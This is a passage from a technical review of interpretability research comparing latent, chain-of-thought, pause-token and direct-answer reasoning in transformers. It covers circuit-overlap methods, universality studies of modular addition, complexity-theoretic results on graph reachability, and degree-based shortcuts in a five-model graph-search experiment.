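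They also measured transfer efficiency. They added one band's extra edges to the core that all five conditions shared, then divided the average gain on other bands by the gain on the original band. A value near 100% means that the edges help every band about equally. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the edges added an average of 73.3 points on other bands and 75.6 on the original. The paper describes these edges as specific to one band, but the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have included every edge outside the core, including many that several bands shared, which would be expected to transfer. The accuracies of the complete circuits are easier to interpret.

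Those averages include one exception. In the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their interchange interventions support this explanation because the interventions don't depend on ACDC. When the researchers copied the model's activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters. The rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

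A negative result like this is only convincing if the method could have found a difference. To check, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. If it began with the other cue, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, the two rules used different components, since disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying and disabling the MLPs in the same layers damaged only recall.

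ACDC and the transfer test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. A circuit for one rule scored 57.7% on the other rule when choosing between the two rules' answers, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other (transfer efficiency was about −0.06).

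This control makes the copying result much more persuasive, although the two rules were designed to be different and the test might miss a subtler difference. Two other checks support the same conclusion. A second search method, which ranks edges by gradients, chose quite different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also did not perform consistently better on their own band. On a grammar task, where the model chose between "is" and "are", circuits again transferred well between bands.

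All of this evidence comes from comparisons within single models. It also doesn't show at which position a model uses an edge, which matters especially for reasoning models, because ACDC makes one decision about each edge and applies it at every position. If a Coconut model used an edge at its second latent step, and a chain-of-thought model used the same edge only while writing the final answer, both circuits would contain that edge and the overlap would hide the difference in timing.

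### Many valid explanations for one network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

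Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own in one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might run. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. A perfect interchange score therefore wasn't enough to identify a single algorithm, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

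Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability and conclude that the field's usual standards do not make explanations identifiable. In their experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

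These counts overstate the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference would not matter when asking whether two models reason alike. The networks are also tiny. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but that network was still far simpler than a language model.

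A researcher may wrongly conclude that two models use different algorithms after finding a different valid explanation in each, when both explanations fit both models. Testing every candidate algorithm on both models helps prevent this mistake. So does comparing sets of equivalent networks, as Congruity does, instead of choosing one explanation for each model.

### Whether models converge when the reasoning style is fixed

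The universality hypothesis holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after finding curve detectors and other recurring features in the early layers of many image models. If its strongest form were true, any difference between two reasoning styles would be surprising. But explaining such a difference takes much more care if models with the same reasoning style often differ too.

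Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, they follow the same general principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily.

They tested both on group composition. In one version, the inputs are two ways of reordering five objects, and the answer is the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings. The algorithm they proposed has three steps:

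1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices M(a) and M(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives M(ab), the matrix for the combined reordering.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying M(ab) by the inverse of M(c) and adding up the diagonal of the result. The right answer gives the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score.

A model can use several matrix schemes. The simplest gives each reordering a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This only narrows the answer to half the possibilities, so a model also needs another scheme, such as one that uses four-by-four matrices.

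Chughtai and colleagues analyzed one network in detail. When they removed the part of its activity that matched M(ab) for the four-by-four scheme, its loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They then applied automated measurements to networks trained on seven groups, using two architectures and four random seeds for each. A seed sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. They concluded that every network used a version of their algorithm.

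However, the networks varied in which matrix schemes they learned. Across 50 seeds of the reordering task, with the same architecture and data, most networks learned two schemes, typically the plus-or-minus one and a four-by-four one, but some learned others or more than two. This supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. It also makes comparing two single models risky, since two seeds of the same model could easily differ in this way.

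Modular addition, or addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, is a special case of this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can solve even this simple problem in different ways. They mostly analyzed networks that place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its value. With twelve numbers, 3 is at 90 degrees and 6 is at 180.

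The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, just as a clock hand moves on from 10 by 3 hours to reach 1. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice it falls in. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 4 and 4, 2 and 6, and 1 and 7 all add up to 8. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for each pair. The pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.5 and 0, because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't belong to any slice.

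Networks work around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all of them. Both algorithms can therefore reach perfect accuracy, so researchers can tell them apart only by checking how confidence varies across inputs or by examining the network's internals.

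The strength of attention largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Networks whose heads attended equally to both inputs tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied a parameter that mixed the two kinds of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher value. Some networks near the boundary seemed to combine the two algorithms. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers placed their numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

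*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had treated the pizza network's MLP as a black box. They showed that it doubled the angle of the midpoint by checking its output for every possible input, but did not explain how its neurons did so. "Pizza" therefore described what one part of the network produced, and left open how similar the underlying mechanism was to that of a clock.

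*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a network, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. One cluster in a pizza network that added numbers modulo 59 responded to numbers about four apart. Several clusters with different spacings combine to identify a single answer.

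The paper reanalyses one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks and finds this pattern there as well as in a clock network. Reordering the inputs also makes the pizza neurons look almost identical to the simpler neurons of other networks. This is good evidence that clock and pizza networks share a plan, but the extra factor in the pizza network's scores remains. Both kinds of network narrow down the answer with several spacings, but they combine the inputs differently. A comparison of reasoning styles could likewise find them the same or different depending on the level of description, which is another reason to choose that level in advance.

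The evidence from language models is thinner. Sun and Toneva's test on "John gave the drink to" builds on two circuit studies from 2024. Merullo and colleagues compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes. Each study found that the models it compared share one circuit, though the larger Pythia models need more components to carry it out. Tigges and colleagues also followed the circuit through training and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the heads involved changed.

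So models in the same family can converge despite differences in size, but models from different families may not. Both studies compared whole heads, however. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the structural differences they found affected what the circuits do, and Merullo and colleagues ran only one search per task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that differently worded prompts for this task produce different groups of circuits within a single model. The same head could carry different signals for different wordings, so a list of shared heads can make two computations look more alike than they are.

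### What a difference between reasoning styles has to beat

Variation between searches is likely to be a serious problem for reasoning models, because they may have many redundant pathways to an answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, which found that a seven-billion-parameter Llama model doing chain-of-thought reasoning used several pathways at the same time to produce the answer. Some drew on the written reasoning, and others on the question or the worked examples in the prompt. A pruning method might keep one of these pathways in a chain-of-thought model and another in a latent model, even if both models had all of them.

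The first comparison is therefore between repeated searches on the same model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that most searches find. If two reasoning styles have an overlap of 0.37 and repeated searches on one model have an overlap of 0.39, there is very little evidence that the styles use different circuits.

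Repeating the circuit search on the same model doesn't show how much the result depends on the training seed, so the comparison also needs several separately trained models of each style. This matters most for models trained from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may vary less, but that variation also needs to be measured.

A convincing comparison would take at least four seeds in each style. Suppose a researcher trains three models in each style and finds that models in different styles are less alike than models in the same style. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. Even if the true division gave the largest difference of the ten, a random division would do as well one time in ten, which falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty. With four models in each style there are 35 divisions, so the best possible result is one in 35,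 which meets the standard.

Even if the circuits differed reliably, a transfer test would still be needed, because the gaps between word-frequency bands were reliable too. The strongest evidence would resemble the result on the two-rule task, where circuits worked across repeated searches for the same rule but failed on the other rule. For reasoning styles, this would mean that swapping circuits or activations works between seeds of the same style but not between styles.

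## What each reasoning style can compute in principle

Theory can sometimes rule out a shared algorithm before anyone inspects the models. If an algorithm needs twenty steps and a model can perform only six, the model must either solve the task another way or fail on some inputs. But two reasoning styles that can both run an algorithm may still learn different ones.

Most of this theory is about graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether the arrows in a graph lead from one node to another. Tom's puzzle is an example, and a seven-node version is small enough for us to count the steps by hand.

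### A search on seven nodes

The smaller puzzle has six facts. Tom is a terpus and a dumpus. Every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Every dumpus is a wumpus, and every scrompus is a wumpus. The question is again whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus.

A latent vector can hold several node names at once, so a latent model can follow every arrow out of the nodes it has reached. A model that reasons in writing follows one node at a time and may have to back out of a dead end. The table counts written steps the way Ma and Sojoudi (2026) do in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, which studies depth-first search. Their model moves to an unvisited neighbour if the current node has one. Otherwise it writes the name of the node it came from, so going back also uses a token.

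| Step | Latent vector | Lucky written chain | Unlucky written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| 1 | adds terpus, dumpus | terpus | dumpus |
| 2 | adds brimpus, wumpus | brimpus | wumpus |
| 3 | adds lempus | lempus | back to dumpus |
| 4 | | | back to Tom |
| 5 | | | terpus |
| 6 | | | brimpus |
| 7 | | | lempus |

The latent model needs three steps, while the written chain needs three or seven depending on its first choice. The gap grows with the number of branches. If Tom belonged to ten categories and nine began dead ends three nodes long, the latent model would still need three steps, but a written chain that tried all nine dead ends first would need 57.

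Instead of searching depth-first, a written chain could list the frontier one level at a time: terpus, dumpus, brimpus, wumpus, lempus. This takes five tokens and is the same algorithm as the latent one if both are described as "expand everything reached so far". Breadth-first search prevents the two models from learning the same algorithm only if the written model can't write a token for every node it reaches. That is roughly true of models trained on ProsQA, because the written solutions they learn from contain only the shortest route.

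### How one vector can hold a set of nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can solve reachability in about D latent steps. Here D is the graph's diameter, the greatest number of arrows on any shortest route between two of its nodes. A single setting of the weights works for every graph up to a chosen size. They construct these weights by hand so that, after c steps, the latent vector is

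t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × (sum of the name vectors of all nodes in V(c))

where V(c) is the set of nodes within c arrows of the start. They call this mixture a superposition. Every name has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so the names don't interfere. The model then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention heads copy the two ends of each arrow onto a marker token that follows the arrow in the prompt.
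2. In the second layer, the current latent vector attends to every marker whose arrow starts at a node in V(c), and adds the node at the other end.
3. An MLP removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining ones equal weight.
4. The result becomes the next input. After the last step, an answer token compares the two candidates and picks the one that is stronger in the vector.

In the small puzzle, the vector holds five names after two steps, each with a weight of about 0.45. After three steps, it holds six names, including "lempus", each with a weight of about 0.41, while "scrompus" has a weight of zero.

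V(c) contains the earlier nodes as well as the frontier, which matters when a model takes more steps than necessary. No arrow leaves "lempus", so the frontier at depth four is empty, and a model that kept only the frontier would lose the answer. Coconut takes six steps on every ProsQA puzzle, so it must have some way to keep what it has found. Cheng and Zhang's comparison uses the frontier alone, so even a perfect copy of this construction would match their algorithm only in part.

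For written steps, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which the number of steps grows with n², where n is the number of nodes. This was the best method known, but nobody had shown that written reasoning needs that many steps. Ma and Sojoudi have since constructed a two-layer transformer that carries out depth-first search exactly. The search enters each node at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it takes at most 2(n − 1) written steps. Their model's width grows in proportion to the number of nodes, much as the latent model's width grows with its vocabulary. With comparable widths, then, latent reasoning takes D steps and written reasoning takes about 2n. On a single unbranched line of nodes, both take n − 1 steps to get from one end to the other.

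Existing lower bounds on the number of written steps assume a more restricted model. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) cut the text at an arbitrary point and let only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of attended tokens cross the cut at each step. They prove that such a model must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of arrows. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for models whose attention heads each read a single position.

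These bounds are consistent with the 2(n − 1) figure, even though a dense graph can have close to n² arrows, because Ma and Sojoudi's model can process all the arrows leaving a node, and all the nodes it has visited, in one attention step. The speed of written search therefore depends on how much information the model can gather for each token. Real models lie somewhere between the two assumptions. In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used on reachability grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

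### Steps and circuit depth

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare the two styles on a much wider range of problems. They describe a problem as a network of small operations, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. Carmen's problem has three operations but a depth of two, because 10×3 and 5×8 don't depend on each other.

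Proofs show that a written chain can evaluate any such network in a number of steps proportional to the network's size, and that a latent model can do so in a number proportional to the network's depth. For example, a latent model could compute 30 and 40 at the same time and then add them, while the written solution needs three equations.

Xu and Sato use classes of yes-or-no problems from circuit theory to find out what each style cannot do. In each class, the circuit for an input of length n has polynomially many gates in n and a depth proportional to (log n)^k, which is constant when k = 0.

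| Class | Gates that its circuits may use |
|---|---|
| NC^k | AND, OR and NOT, each with a fixed number of inputs |
| AC^k | AND and OR with any number of inputs, and NOT |
| TC^k | The same as AC^k, plus gates that test whether enough of their inputs are true |

For k of at least 1, their main results are

latent thought with (log n)^k steps = TC^k

chain of thought with (log n)^k steps ⊆ TC^(k−1)

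The first result assumes that each number in the model has about log n bits. With a fixed number of bits, latent thought reaches AC^k instead. Both results apply to deterministic models whose width can grow polynomially with the input length.

The difference is easiest to see when k = 1. For an input of 1,000 symbols, log n is about 10. Ten written tokens from a two-letter alphabet can form only 1,024 different chains, so a circuit of constant depth can try them all in parallel and find the one the model would have written. This search doesn't work for latent vectors, which have far too many possible values.

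Written chains of this length are strictly weaker only if TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k. This assumption is standard but unproven.

Reachability belongs to TC^1, so a wide enough latent model can solve it in a number of steps proportional to log n, even when the route is long. On a line of 64 nodes, following one arrow per step takes 63 steps. A faster method finds which nodes are up to two arrows apart, then four, then eight, and covers the line in six rounds, but it has to keep track of pairs of nodes instead of a single set. Two latent models with the same training data could therefore search differently, and a comparison with written reasoning might give a different result for each.

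Direct-answer models are more limited. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes in its review of earlier theory that standard transformers of fixed depth stay within TC^0. Pause tokens add positions but no depth, so a polynomial number of them doesn't take a model out of that class. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a simple task that such models probably can't solve at every input size. The input describes two separate lines of nodes, and the model must name the last node on the line that contains a given node. The proof assumes that TC^0 differs from NC^1, which is another standard conjecture.

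### Counting by random sampling

Written reasoning has its own advantage on some counting problems. For example, four of the eight ways to set A, B and C to true or false satisfy the formula "(A and B) or (not A and C)". Checking all eight is easy, but each extra variable doubles the number of settings.

A model can estimate the count by writing down random settings, checking each one and multiplying the share that succeed by the total number of settings. If very few settings succeed, it needs a better sampling method, and such methods exist for formulas of this type. Chain of thought supplies the randomness because the model can sample each token from its predicted probabilities. Coconut's latent steps are deterministic, so running them again on the same input gives the same vectors.

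Xu and Sato describe the difference using two classes of counting problem. FPRAS contains the problems for which a randomised algorithm can, in polynomial time, get within any chosen percentage of the right count with any chosen probability below 1. FPTAS contains those for which a deterministic algorithm can always get that close in polynomial time. If some problems with a suitable recursive structure are in FPRAS but not FPTAS, then chain of thought with polynomially many steps can approximate counts that latent thought cannot. The same holds for sampling solutions almost uniformly.

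This advantage matters little for Tom's or Carmen's problem, since each has one right answer and requires no random choices. It also depends on Xu and Sato's definition of latent thought, which allows sampling for output tokens but not during latent steps. The theorem would not cover a method that added random noise to the latent vectors.

### Why a possible algorithm may not be the one a model learns

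All of these results concern what a model can compute with some setting of its weights. The circuit classes also describe how the required resources grow with the input, so we can conclude little from them about puzzles as small as those in ProsQA. Hao and colleagues trained a direct-answer GPT-2 model in stages, and it solved over 95% of these puzzles without any thinking steps. Its twelve layers seem to provide enough depth for puzzles of this size, though perhaps not for larger ones.

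Depth can also remove the need for backtracking. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can check whether the target lies within L arrows before it chooses each move, where

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

Four layers give L = 3, which is enough to determine, starting from Tom, that "terpus" leads to "lempus" and "dumpus" does not. The model would write the shortest route without first writing a wrong step, even though its layers had examined several branches at once. A parallel search can therefore produce a chain that names one node at a time, which makes the text a poor guide to the algorithm. However, the proof lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which GPT-2 can't do.

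The vector's width limits the latent construction. Giving every name a direction at right angles to all the others requires at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 entries, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A real model could use directions that are only nearly at right angles, but the names would then interfere with each other somewhat. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that width affected the accuracy of latent models trained from scratch much more than depth did, and that only models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition.

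The separations can also close with a larger step budget. Xu and Sato trained models to decide reachability on 32-node graphs. They used a looped transformer to represent latent thought because they found it easier to train than Coconut.

| Model | Steps or loops | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Looped | 4 | 95.8 |
| Looped | 8 | 99.0 |
| Written steps | 8 | 81.0 |
| Written steps | 32 | 88.2 |
| Written steps | 64 | 100.0 |

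The looped model needed far fewer steps, as the theory predicts, though each loop takes more computation than writing one token because it recomputes every position. With 64 steps, the chain-of-thought model caught up. Amiri and colleagues note that written chains of polynomial length are enough to solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So for yes-or-no questions, the two styles differ mainly in how many steps they need.

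Training can also fail to find an algorithm that the model is able to run. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Some transformers can represent the answer without any written steps, but Amiri and colleagues report that they struggle to learn it on long strings. The researchers trained models on strings of up to 500 digits, with a running parity as the chain of thought. The models succeeded with the full chain and with chains that kept about one step in three, but not with much shorter ones. Filler dots helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the digits.

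The same caution applies to written reasoning on ProsQA. Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles with routes of three or four steps. A two-layer Coconut model got almost all of them right, while a chain-of-thought model got about 75% right with two layers and 83% with twelve. Two layers are enough for an exact written search, so the likely problem is the chain-of-thought model's training data, which contained only shortest routes and no examples of backing out of a dead end.

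Two proofs about training make a difference between the styles more plausible. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Superposition* that when a simplified latent model learns from shortest routes, its attention to the arrows leaving nodes it has already reached grows at first and then, under mild conditions, stops growing. This limit leads the model to spread its weight over several branches instead of putting it all on one. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a simplified written model can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs. But both proofs take the first layer as given and train only part of the second. The written model also learns from chains that include backtracking, which ProsQA's solutions do not.

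## Five models trained from scratch on one graph task

Cheng and Zhang avoid these simplifications by training very small but complete transformers. They gave five models the same backbone, graph problems and training budget, and varied the reasoning style. Every model started from random weights, so none could have learned a way to solve the problems from earlier training on text. Their preprint is the most direct test so far of whether different reasoning styles lead to different algorithms.

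### The task and the models

The task, ProsQA-Ext, is an extended version of ProsQA with facts in the form "A is B". A problem's number of hops is the number of arrows on the shortest route, so the puzzle about Tom has three. Cheng and Zhang trained the models on 400,000 problems with 3 to 6 hops and tested them on new problems of the same lengths and on problems with 7 to 12 hops. The training graphs resemble ProsQA's in size, route length and number of shortest routes. The names and the order of the facts and of the two candidate answers are random.

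The backbone is a four-layer GPTNeoX network, a standard transformer design, with 256-entry vectors and four attention heads per layer. The five models differ as follows.

| Model | What follows the question | What the model can read when it answers | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | The question | Answers |
| Chain of thought | A written proof | The question and the proof | Shortest proofs and answers |
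| Pause token | Six copies of one learned vector | The question and the pause positions | Answers |
| Full-latent | Six latent steps | The question and the latent steps | Answers |
| Bottleneck-latent | Six latent steps | Only the six latent vectors | Answers |

The bottleneck-latent model discards the question and its cache after the sixth latent step. It then starts a new pass with the six latent vectors as its only input, so those vectors must contain everything it needs to write "Tom is a lempus". Cheng and Zhang added this model because the full-latent model can still attend to the question while answering, and might pick up a statistical pattern there.

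The full-latent model works like Coconut but never sees a written solution. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, latent steps trained on answers alone did no better on ProsQA than answering directly. Cheng and Zhang's latent models did far better under the same kind of supervision. They had 22 times as many training problems as ProsQA's 17,886, and they were trained from scratch instead of starting from GPT-2's weights. Either difference might explain the better results.

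### Accuracy within and beyond the training range

On new problems with 3 to 6 hops, both latent models were almost perfect and the pause-token model was close behind. The chain-of-thought model was accurate overall but got worse as the routes grew longer. The direct model was the least accurate, and its accuracy depended more on the random seed. Cheng and Zhang describe the models' performance in this range as similar, which is fair for the first four but overstates the direct model's accuracy.

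The order changed at 7 to 12 hops. The latent models stayed clearly ahead of the pause-token and direct models, with the bottleneck version slightly ahead of the full one. The chain-of-thought model did worst, although it was the only one trained on worked solutions. Cheng and Zhang give these accuracies in charts but not in the text, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any gap.

Models that agree on familiar problems but disagree on unfamiliar ones may be using different procedures, like the two programs that disagreed about [1, 2, 7], or the same procedure with different limits. For example, a written search that breaks down after six sentences would fail on the unfamiliar problems even if it matched the latent search up to that point.

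### Comparing the models with a forward search

Cheng and Zhang next used representational similarity analysis to compare each model's vectors with the frontier of a forward search. On problems with four and eight hops, the grids for the direct and pause-token models showed almost no progression. The chain-of-thought model's grid showed some, which they attribute to its training on step-by-step proofs. In both latent models, later latent steps matched deeper frontiers, forming a visible diagonal in the grids.

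They also compared the models with a backward search, which starts from both candidates and repeatedly follows the arrows in reverse. No model matched it consistently. This version of backward search pools the nodes found from the two candidates, so it may be a poor match for a model that traces back from only one.

The forward comparison puts the chain-of-thought model at a disadvantage. The 21-token limit leaves room for at most seven sentences such as "A is B", so the grid misses at least the last five sentences of a complete 12-hop proof. A written proof also names only one node from each frontier, so even a model that followed the right route could match only part of each frontier.

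Cheng and Zhang's diagonality score compares the best path that never moves back with the best single position and with the best position in each row. Suppose a model has three thinking positions, and its vectors correlate with the frontiers at three depths like this:

| Depth | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

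Within each row, the highest correlation becomes 1, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0. The best single position is the second, which scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. Taking the best position in every row gives 3, but requires moving back from position 3 to position 2. The best path that never moves back scores 2.5, halfway from 2 to 3, so diagonality is 0.5. Swapping the last two values in the bottom row would put the peaks in order and raise diagonality to 1.

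Cheng and Zhang acknowledge that diagonality ignores the strength of the correlations. Random correlations can also score well, and in a grid with two depths and two positions they produce a perfect score one time in four. Perfect scores become rarer in larger grids, but the score expected by chance still depends on the grid's shape. The latent grids have six positions, while the chain-of-thought grids have more than 20. Comparing each score with scores from shuffled grids of the same shape would make it easier to interpret.

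The bottleneck-latent model had the highest and most consistent diagonality from 3 to 12 hops, followed by the full-latent model. A pattern that persists over ten route lengths is unlikely to be pure chance, even though all ten scores come from the same trained models. It is reasonable evidence that the latent vectors change in the order a forward search would predict, but much weaker evidence of how the other three models found their answers.

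### Shortcuts in the training graphs

The other three models were accurate on familiar problems but showed little sign of a search, so Cheng and Zhang looked for shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Here the cues involve a node's in-degree, the number of arrows pointing to it, and its out-degree, the number of arrows leaving it.

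Correct candidates in the training graphs tend to have a lower in-degree than incorrect ones. There is also a cue at the first step, because the start node's successors (the nodes one arrow from it) that lead to the right answer tend to have a lower in-degree and a higher out-degree than the other successors.

Tom's original puzzle, with its 23 facts, contains the second cue. Tom's two successors, "terpus" and "dumpus", each have an in-degree of one, but four arrows leave "terpus" and none leave "dumpus". A model could correctly begin with "Tom is a terpus" by choosing the node with more outgoing arrows, without finding a route to "lempus".

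This cue probably comes from how ProsQA builds its graphs. Hao and colleagues' generator adds nodes one at a time and draws arrows into each new node from earlier ones. Early nodes have more chances to gain outgoing arrows, so they tend to lead to more nodes. The cue in the candidates may come from selecting problems with long routes, because every extra arrow into a candidate could have created a shorter route.

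Cheng and Zhang are inconsistent about these cues. They say when describing the task that no superficial feature gives away the answer, but later report in their results that the training graphs inherited degree cues from ProsQA. Random names and ordering do remove some shortcuts, but the later statement is clearly right about the training graphs.

To find out which models used the cues, they built pairs of problems that differ in one feature. In the first set, they took one or two arrows outside the correct route and pointed them at either the correct candidate or the incorrect one. This changes which candidate has the lower in-degree but not the answer. The direct and pause-token models were much more accurate when the correct candidate had the lower in-degree, on both short and long routes. The effect on the latent models was much smaller, and the chain-of-thought model's accuracy barely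 changed.

In the second set, the starting node had two successors, only one of which led to the answer. Cheng and Zhang rearranged the arrows around the two successors so that the correct one had either the lower or the higher value of in-degree minus out-degree. The chain-of-thought model tended to choose the successor with the lower value, and this affected both its first sentence and its final answer. The rearrangement had little effect on the other four models.

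These paired tests are the strongest part of the comparison because they change a specific feature and measure the effect on the answer, so they don't depend on interpreting correlations. They show that the direct and pause-token models relied partly on one cue and the chain-of-thought model relied partly on another. A model could still combine a cue with some real search.

Training on written routes may encourage a shortcut that fails at the first step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) examines graphs in which several separate lines of nodes leave the start and one of them ends at the goal. During training, the model sees the correct route up to the node it has to predict, so it can find every node after the first by looking up the only arrow that leaves the current node. Only the first choice requires looking ahead, and the models never learned to make it. With d lines to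 choose from, they were right about one time in d.

When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed the line from that node to its end, even if it missed the goal. They learned the task when the researchers changed the training to rule out this shortcut. The weakness therefore came from how the models learned to write routes, and written reasoning need not always have it. The models had to guess the first step because node degrees in those graphs gave no clue to it, unlike in Cheng and Zhang's training graphs.

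The same paired tests can't rule out every shortcut in the latent models. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports that BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on logic problems by using statistical features of the examples, then failed on other problems of the same kind. Such features are hard to remove because they can be very numerous and complicated. Cheng and Zhang tested two of them. Their longer problems test the latent models more broadly, but also complicate the comparison with the other models.

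### How the longer test problems differ

The 7-to-12-hop problems don't come from the ProsQA generator. Cheng and Zhang used a separate procedure for a route of H hops:

1. Build two separate lines of H arrows each.
2. Give each line 13 − H extra nodes. Attach the first to the start of the line, and each of the others to a node in the middle of the line or to an earlier extra node.
3. Add random arrows that end at extra nodes, without creating a cycle, until the graph has 38 arrows.
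4. Choose one line at random and ask whether its start leads to its own end or to the end of the other line.

Each graph has 28 nodes, and exactly one arrow points to each candidate, so in-degree no longer helps tell the candidates apart. A direct or pause-token model that relied entirely on that cue would score about 50% on these problems, however short the route was. Some of the drop in these models' accuracy may therefore come from losing the cue rather than from depth.

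Cheng and Zhang call the result "depth generalization", although the route length and the type of graph both change between training and testing. They note that their paired problems have a different structure from the long test problems, but they don't discuss the change of graph type as an alternative explanation for the drop.

A model that does well on one type of graph can fail on another. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* describes two-layer transformers that found every connection in almost all new 20-node random graphs. The same models got almost no graphs entirely right when each graph was two separate ten-node chains. The longest route in those chains was nine steps, within the range that the paper's theory gives for a simplified two-layer model. The paper traces the failure to a heuristic that predicts a connection when both nodes have a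 high degree. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that disconnected chains remain difficult even for models trained on them, while models trained on grids become nearly perfect.

Cheng and Zhang's longest problems look a lot like disconnected chains. At 12 hops, each line has 13 nodes and only one extra node. This shape, as well as the distance, may have made the problems hard for the direct and pause-token models.

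The two lines in the test are interchangeable until the question specifies one, so a model can't beat guessing unless it connects the starting node to the correct end. The latent models' success is therefore convincing evidence that they use the graph's connections. But high accuracy alone doesn't show that they search forward, because a model could also work out which nodes belong to the same line while ignoring the direction of the arrows.

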